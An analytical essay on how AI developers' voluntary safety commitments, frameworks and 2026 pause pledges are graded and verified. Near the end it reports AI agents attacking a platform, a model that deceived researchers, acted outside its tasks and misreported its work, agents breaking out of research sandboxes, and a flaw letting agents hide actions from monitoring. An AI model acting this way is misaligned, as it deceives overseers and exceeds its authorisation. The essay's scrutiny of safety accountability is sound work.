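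A company with one software toolkit can therefore get the same score of 1 as a company that employs a large research staff. The score doesn't measure whether the research was good, whether anyone used it, or whether it kept up with the company's models. A company that already has the point can't raise its score by doing more research, and it can cut its research drastically without losing the point.

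The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships against child abuse material, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting such material. Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators may leave out valuable information, but they chose them because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgment. They released every score with its justification so that others can regrade the companies.

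None of the 30 indicators measures whether a model does what people intend. Several give a company the same point for publishing safety evaluations or red-teaming results, whether those results are reassuring or alarming.

### Secrecy and inaction get the same score

Let q be the share of companies that take some action, and r the share of those that publish adequate evidence of it. If the published evidence is truthful, the average score is

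q × r.

The average score of 17% for weight security could mean that every company secures its weights but only one in six publishes the evidence, or that only one in six secures them and all of those publish it. The score would be the same in both cases, but the risk of theft would be much greater in the second.

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven in full and still score close to zero on them by publishing nothing about them. It might have good reason to withhold details of its weight security, since explaining how it detects disloyal employees could help them avoid detection.

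Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this but defend their method. They argue that the companies made the commitments publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency, so the public may fairly ask for evidence. Using only companies' own documents also treats companies alike, because each controls what it publishes. And at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, which the researchers say suggests that others could disclose more without harm.

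The first two arguments seem right if the aim is to judge what companies have shown the public, but the score still doesn't measure what companies have done. The third argument is weaker than it looks for insider threats. Anthropic was the only model developer to earn that point, because a policy document indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Other companies could safely publish a similar line, but readers would learn little from it about whether the programme works.

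Wang and colleagues report that their scores broadly agree with a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, for which a journalist asked the first seven signatories what they had done and got replies from six. This agreement adds little support for the scores, because those replies were also the companies' own accounts.

Even a perfect record of keeping the commitments would not show whether they changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the commitments better.

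### The 20% compute pledge

Vague wording was one of the main problems with the White House commitments, so a promise with a number in it might be easier to score. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used for AI research.

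Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

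According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. If that is right, OpenAI was far short of 20% a year but on schedule if the bulk was due in the fourth year. In that last case, nobody could have declared the promise broken before 2027 if the team had survived. OpenAI could also argue that it made the promise to the effort, not to the team, and that other safety work counts.

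To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it went to this work. Both figures were internal, so outsiders could not verify the promise, even though the number made it sound precise. The public's information came from current and former employees, some of whom feared losing their equity in the company for talking.

The White House study's rules would have excluded Kahn's report because it came from the press. In the year OpenAI disbanded the team, it kept its point for advancing safety research.

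### How new criteria change the scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led annual rating, asks companies 100 questions about their main models, including how they allocate compute across teams. An audited answer to that question every year would have made the 20% pledge easier to check. The Index is meant to measure only disclosure, so the gap between what companies do and what they publish matters less. But its history shows how much a score can change when the method changes.

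| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition, using information already public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same questions, but companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | New questions, some with stricter criteria |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) attributes much of the rise in 2024 to the new procedure, which led companies to publish information about an average of 16.6 indicators that they had not made public before. The Index is meant to measure transparency, so this was a real gain. But if companies responded to the White House study in the same way, by publishing a paragraph about something they already did, their scores would rise even if they kept their promises no better than before.

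The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that the new edition made several indicators stricter. It also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score. Separating these effects would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

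Companies also find some disclosures much easier than others. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers scored best on areas such as capabilities and basic facts about a model, where disclosure helps attract customers. Reporting a model's capabilities was likewise one of only two White House indicators that all 16 companies met.

The choice of questions in a rating can reverse the order in which companies rank. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 Index, the highest score in the Index's history, while OpenAI was in a middle group that averaged 36. In the White House study, OpenAI scored 83% and IBM 53%. Two researchers worked on both ratings, and both ratings give credit for public documentation. The ratings cover different periods, but the choice of questions probably explains more of the difference. Many of the Index's questions are about training data and resources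 such as energy and water, while the White House study includes questions about red-teaming and rewards for reporting faults.

### Could anyone score the 2026 accord?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

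At first the accord had no timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for several steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table applies the 2023 study's approach to these steps. Its last two columns are suggestions, not part of the accord.

| Promise | Date | Evidence for a point | What the point would leave open |
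|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Auditor confirms its appointment and scope | Access, independence and findings |
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Company names the team's head and powers | Whether it can stop a release |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | A public document | Whether the controls work |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Published standards | Whether they are demanding |
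| Hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | Date and list of members | What the committee learned and did |

The dates make the accord easier to score than the 2023 commitments, but some of the wording has become weaker. The September text, as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has each company "empower" an internal team. In December the companies agreed to "form" one. Only Google and Inflection met Wang and colleagues' indicator for empowering trust and safety teams, because it required evidence of authority or resources. OpenAI got a 0 even though it had formed a Safety and Security Committee. A grader could therefore pass companies under the December wording that would fail under the September wording. Companies also promise only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

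Hiring an auditor is the easiest step to verify, since the auditor can confirm it. But if all six companies hire one, a point for doing so won't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The audits themselves might, since they could differ widely. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One auditor could spend months testing unreleased models while another read through the company's procedures, and both companies would get a 1. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a company could comply in full while the public learned only the auditor's name. A published opinion that included the faults found and what the auditor was not allowed to see would be much better evidence.

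The promise most closely related to alignment is that companies will ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". There is no point at which it can be judged fulfilled, and a year without reported breaches could mean either good behaviour or poor monitoring. But an organisation whose systems a model has entered can report the intrusion itself, so a grader would not have to rely entirely on the developer or an auditor paid by the developer.

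## Grading the text of company safety frameworks

The 2023 commitments to the White House were vague about what each company had to do, and in the next set, each company agreed to write that down itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments (archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess the risks of its models and when it might not deploy one. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025).

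METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve signatories that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, names six that have not, including Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese developer Zhipu. But the Future of Life Institute recorded a published framework for Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai. The two organisations may have checked at different times or disagreed about what counts as a framework.

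### How SaferAI turns a document into a percentage

SaferAI began rating companies in October 2024. For its July 2025 ratings, it graded their safety frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It extended the grading to all twelve frameworks in a study first released in December 2025 and since revised.

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and SaferAI groups them under four headings with equal weight:

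- risk identification, including the search for risks nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and what measurements would show that it has reached the limit
- risk treatment, meaning security, safeguards against misuse and measures against loss of control
- risk governance, such as who decides, who can object and who audits

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on a criterion. A score of 0 means the company never mentions it, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. SaferAI made the steps smaller near the ends because it thinks the difference between no mention and a bare mention deserves more precision than differences in the middle.

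The overall score is a weighted average. If sⱼ is a framework's score on criterion j and wⱼ the weight of that criterion, then

S = Σ wⱼsⱼ, with weights that add up to 1.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a grading sheet whose criteria match SaferAI's, grades decision-making on four criteria. Anthropic received 25% for naming someone responsible for each risk, 0% for a risk committee of managers, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for procedures after an incident, an average of 44%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the risk governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total, so each criterion counts for 1/64 of the total. If Anthropic created a risk committee and described it perfectly, its overall score would rise by 1.6 percentage points.

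Averaging scores also lets a company make up for a serious gap with strength elsewhere. For example, three pages on encryption can offset the lack of a rule for stopping development.

### "We will" and "we may consider"

The scores for external audit cover most of the scale, so they give a good idea of what each step means.

| Score | Company | Outside review in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | G42 | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework, and expert advice on assessments |
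| 75% | Anthropic | Roughly yearly reviews by a third party, limited to whether the company followed its procedures |
| 50% | OpenAI | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework |
| 25% | Cohere | Outside attempts to break into its systems, and red-teaming |
| 10% | Microsoft | A remark on the value of learning from external review |

SaferAI gives lower scores to discretionary wording. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores on several criteria as a result.

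Marking down loose wording seems right for a document that is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account. If a year passes without an outside test, a company that wrote "we will commission a test every year" has broken its word, but one that wrote "we may consider commissioning a test" has not. Nobody can use the second sentence to predict what the company will do, because it is compatible with any action. SaferAI accepts that an independent auditor can make up for loose wording by checking the practice directly, and some criteria give credit for that.

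### What came out

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Abu Dhabi's G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
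| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

These scores are low, but they are measured against a deliberately high standard. The nuclear industry has had decades to develop its practices, and SaferAI says its criteria are aspirational and go beyond what AI companies could be expected to do now. Anthropic's 34% reflects that standard and isn't the share of its risks that it manages.

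Companies did best on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did worst on looking for unknown risks, where none scored above 10%, and on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, where all twelve scored zero.

Only a small part of the grading concerns alignment. SaferAI calls measures against loss of control "assurance processes", meaning evidence that a model won't cause harm even though it is able to. The median score for these was 6%. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to say how much risk from misalignment it would accept, because it regards its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory. A framework can earn most of its points for security, misuse and committees, so its total score could easily rise without any improvement in its plans for a misaligned model.

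### Whether another grader would agree

One SaferAI researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had two people separately score everything for the White House commitments. SaferAI concedes that reasonable graders might disagree, for instance over whether a company has addressed something "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), but it published no rate of agreement.

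A rough comparison of the July 2025 grading sheet with the later study shows that the graders probably changed their minds about the same text. Anthropic's score for naming people responsible for risks rose from 25% to 50%, and its score for incident procedures fell from 75% to 50%. OpenAI's score for rules on going ahead with a model rose from 50% to 75%. According to SaferAI, only xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during its analysis.

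The overall scores changed much less between SaferAI's ratings of July 2025 and the later study. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while the scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed the same. Anthropic's average for decision-making was 44% both times because the two changes cancelled out. An overall score is therefore probably repeatable to within a few points, at least when the same organisation does the grading, but a one-step change on a single criterion could be noise.

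Comparisons with the first ratings, from October 2024, are less reliable because SaferAI based those ratings on everything a company had published, including system cards and research. It later graded only the frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in 2024, and some of the drop may come from the narrower scope.

### From a good document to a safe company

A company can improve the text of its safety framework without changing anything else. SaferAI published its grading criteria, its reasons for every score and its suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. Others can use this material to check the grading, but a company that wants a better score can also use it to work out which sentences to add.

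The last column of the table of results shows how far a company could get that way. For each criterion, SaferAI took the best score that any company had achieved, then combined these with the usual weights:

S_max = Σ wⱼ · maxᵢ sᵢⱼ = 54%,

where sᵢⱼ is company i's score on criterion j. SaferAI takes this as a sign that companies could do much better by adopting each other's practices. But a company with the median score of 18% could also triple it by copying passages from its rivals' public documents. SaferAI warns that public grading may encourage commitments made mainly for the sake of reputation.

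Companies outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders may have something to learn from them, but it may also be easier for a company to promise annual audits of dangerous models when it is unlikely to build one soon. G42 had a different advantage: SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42's high scores may be deserved, but they are weak evidence that a company can do well without knowing what the graders want.

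SaferAI grades whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a complete framework can still be a bad one. A company can get the points even if it sets a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it, or hires an auditor who lacks the expertise.

A careful company that publishes little will also score badly, as in the White House study. Google DeepMind scored one point below Meta in SaferAI's study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher. These two ratings count factors such as safety research, whereas SaferAI counts explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind's framework is full of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Someone who wants to know which company's models are safer has no obvious reason to prefer SaferAI's ranking.

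### When precise wording exposes a breach

The best argument for grading the text anyway is that precise promises make it easier to tell when a company breaks them. xAI had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Anyone could compare the promise with the release and see that xAI hadn't kept it. Readers could not have learned this from xAI's own account, because the company told a Future of Life Institute survey that its framework was "substantially implemented".

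Frameworks are easier to check when they include numbers. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August. A draft is not yet a commitment, so xAI did not strictly break a promise. But outsiders could notice the problem only because the draft included figures, and they have no such figures to compare with the results of xAI's later models.

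Google DeepMind's framework also became less precise. An earlier version gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and named three internal councils responsible for oversight. In version 3.0, the company removed the figure and replaced the councils with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI marked the company down for both changes.

Grading can at least detect a promise getting weaker, which someone who reads only the latest version would miss. It is harder to tell whether the company has become less careful. It may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or kept the internal rule and shortened the public text. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened unless the company explains the change. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause unilaterally, it did publish its reasons at length.

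The argument also works only for promises that outsiders can see being broken, such as a promise to publish a model card. If a company promised to test its models every three months but tested them every nine, the public would probably learn of it only from an employee.

### What the law changes

Company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation for AI governance. The laws work somewhat differently:

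- SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will extend regulation of the largest developers to New York.
- The EU's code of practice sets criteria for the frameworks that its signatories submit. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act applies to them either way.

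Once a law requires a framework, careful and careless companies alike will publish one, so its existence is hardly informative. Only a missing framework would still be very informative, because it would mean the company was breaking the law.

Regulation has already made another indicator less informative. The Future of Life Institute records whether companies watermark text that their models write. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all do so because a Chinese national standard requires it, so the indicator can't distinguish between them. Google also watermarks text, but the standard doesn't require it to, so its decision is better evidence about the company.

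Enforcement may also make the content of a framework more credible, because it can turn cheap talk into a costly signal. Without enforcement, a company can promise annual audits just as easily whether or not it intends to commission them. If the promise is enforced, a company that didn't intend to hold the audits must either pay for them or risk a fine, while one that planned them anyway pays nothing extra.

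The $1 million fine is small, though, at less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since SB 53 counts a developer as large only if that revenue exceeds $500 million. A company might care more about the lawsuit and the bad publicity, or about several violations at once. The state would also have to find out about the breach, which is hard when outsiders can't check whether the company kept its promise.

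Penalties also give companies a reason to promise less, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own commitments takes less risk by writing "may" than "will". SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but leaves much of the substance to the company. On SaferAI's scale, such a law should raise many scores of zero to 10% or 25% and could lower some scores of 75% and 90%. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their wording in August and September 2025, before the governor signed SB 53, so the law can't explain all of the vagueness. However, the bill was already before the legislature, and the companies could anticipate it.

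Companies can also put their legal obligations and their aspirations in separate documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI graded the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The duty to follow a published framework presumably applies to the compliance document, so the text SaferAI graded may not be the one Anthropic is legally required to follow. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk in general.

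SB 53 may be most useful for tracking changes to frameworks. A large developer that materially alters its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. If that rule had applied in August 2025, xAI would have had to explain why it removed its promise of outside testing.

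## Pledges to pause development and the pauses of 2026

A promise to stop work is probably the most demanding promise a safety framework can contain. In the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the matching safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and stresses that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

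### How the 2023 pledge worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. It pledged to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the processing power a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were.

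The tests were supposed to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Suppose they first detect warning signs at effective compute C, and the danger begins at 6C. A model that passes the tests just below C is next tested just below 4C. That test detects the warning signs while the model is still a factor of about 6/4 = 1.5 below the dangerous level.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

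This promise was precise by the standards of the field, but hard to assess. A company can keep it by having the safeguards ready in time, so a well-run company might never pause. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and later said that the cost had been reasonable. The activation did not show whether Anthropic would have paused if the safeguards had been late.

### From a pledge to a recommendation

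Anthropic loosened parts of the policy several times before it dropped the pledge. The table draws on the company's changelogs.

| Version | Date | Change that bears on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the pledge, doubles the longest interval between tests to six months and drops the sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below |
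| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that third-level security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the unilateral pledge with recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that the company remains free to pause when it sees fit |

Some of these changes had sensible reasons. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished its tests three days late and that the extra time improved them. It also admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. The 2023 text was therefore more precise than the science supported. The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, since Anthropic narrowed the third-level security standard in the same month it declared that standard active.

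In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic writes of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

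Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently out of reach.

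Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels in ways that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. A grader who checked only whether the policy contained the pledge would have scored that option higher.

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

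### Other developers, and the charge of moving goalposts

Three competitors had already made their own promises depend partly on other companies:

- OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.
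- Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
- Meta promised in its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, to stop developing a model whose risk was critical. But it counted only dangers that its own model would uniquely enable, so a rival's equally dangerous model could bring Meta's below the threshold.

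Anthropic drew more criticism than the other companies, probably because people had believed the company. A typical headline was PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

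*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending the rewrite, concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* thought this might be technically true, but already doubted that the company would really wait until its safeguards were sufficient.

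Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on which version of its policy the grader uses. The 2023 policy allowed amendments with the board's approval, so a company that amends the text this way and then follows the new version has complied fully. A grader who uses the 2023 wording would mark the promise as withdrawn rather than broken, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where keeping the pledge would have been hardest.

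### What stopped in 2026

An index that counted the companies that promised to pause regardless of what their rivals did would have fallen in February 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and within weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work.

OpenAI described its summer halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic reported its suspension on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's account of the September halt in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

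| What stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Immediately after the July attack | Workload by workload; many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Before 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra* |
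| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments and external cyber evaluations | Before 31 August | After several weeks |
| OpenAI: RL training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Late September | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later |

The number of pauses depends on which stops are counted. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls the September halt OpenAI's second pause in three months, but OpenAI's August post alone describes three separate stops. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the September halt to 2 September, probably an error for 20 September, the date implied by an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.

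The index would therefore have moved in the opposite direction from companies' conduct. This is only one sequence of events, and the company that weakened its pledge in February was not the one that paused most, but it is a reason to doubt that pledges predict pauses. The 2023 pledge might not have applied in 2026 anyway, because its trigger was a test result showing dangerous capability, and the 2026 halts mostly followed models' misbehaviour and failures of containment. In August, OpenAI was also responding to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

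### A pause is both good and bad news

A simple model shows why pauses are hard to interpret. Let p be the probability of a serious incident if work continues, L the loss that the company would attach to it, and c the cost of pausing. Assume that pausing prevents the incident. The company then pauses if

p × L > c.

In a hypothetical example, a pause would cost a company $100 million and an incident would cost it $1 billion. A company that puts the chance of an incident at 5% continues development, because its expected loss is only $50 million. A company that puts it at 20% pauses, because its expected loss is $200 million. If the first company also counts $2 billion of harm to other people, its expected loss rises to $150 million and it pauses too.

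An observer who sees a pause can infer that p is high, which is bad news about the models, or that the company cares about harm to others, which is good news about the company, or both. A pause may be most attractive to companies whose models behave worst, so by Spence's standard it is a poor signal of alignment.

A pause is stronger evidence of caution once the incident is public. A company that stops to fix a known problem then looks better than one that carries on.

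### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. In CSET's terms, the two-week halt was a sunk cost and the monitoring is an installment cost. The monitoring is potentially the better signal because OpenAI has to keep spending compute on it after public attention fades, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

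Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a clearer commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI's description was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work.

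OpenAI gave up less than it would have by halting all releases. GPT-6 Astra had launched earlier in September, and the company upgraded its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1 at its DevDay event, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. GPT-6.2 Sol later came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost. If the two 6.1 models were similarly close, many programmers lost little from the cancellation. People who wanted an agent to work alone for long periods probably lost more.

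The cancellation also has an ordinary commercial explanation. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so a company indifferent to catastrophic risk might have held it back too. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It would be better evidence of alignment progress if OpenAI published how often 6.1 and 6.2 went beyond their instructions in the same tests.

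### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can see that a model is missing from a company's product list, but they cannot see whether a training run has stopped. OpenAI published its account of the September restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed, so an observer relying on that announcement would have recorded a pause three times as long as the real one.

OpenAI produced some evidence that it had used the pause for security work. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw after OpenAI reported it. Outsiders can check that record,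 but it confirms only a small part of the work.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes, so the public evidence for the fixes comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

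### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Roughly, the promise requires a delay if

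H and (L or S) and not A,

where H means that Anthropic has a highly capable model, L that it is clearly in the lead, S that all its relevant rivals are demonstrably careful, and A that its own safeguards meet the required standard. If a careless rival is close behind, both L and S are false and nothing in the promise requires a delay. That is also the situation in which a company would feel the most pressure to cut corners.

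To judge whether Anthropic kept its promise, a grader would need to know what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The requirement that all rivals be careful is also hard to meet. If there were five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of making a strong case, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

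The promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, requires either models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold, so by its own judgment the promises had probably not yet come into force, and it could have trained all year without breaking them.

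Anthropic's case for making the promise conditional is that a pause by one company may not reduce the total risk. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Suppose that a developer's own work adds r to the risk of catastrophe, and that its absence would raise the risk from everyone else by Δ. A pause then reduces total risk only if

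Δ < r.

With r at one percentage point, a pause helps if competitors become half a point more dangerous and does harm if they become two points more dangerous. Nobody has measured Δ. The argument is plausible for a year-long pause, during which a company could lose its lead, customers and researchers. It is much weaker for pauses like those of 2026, since OpenAI stopped for two weeks in the summer and still launched its flagship in September. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably do.

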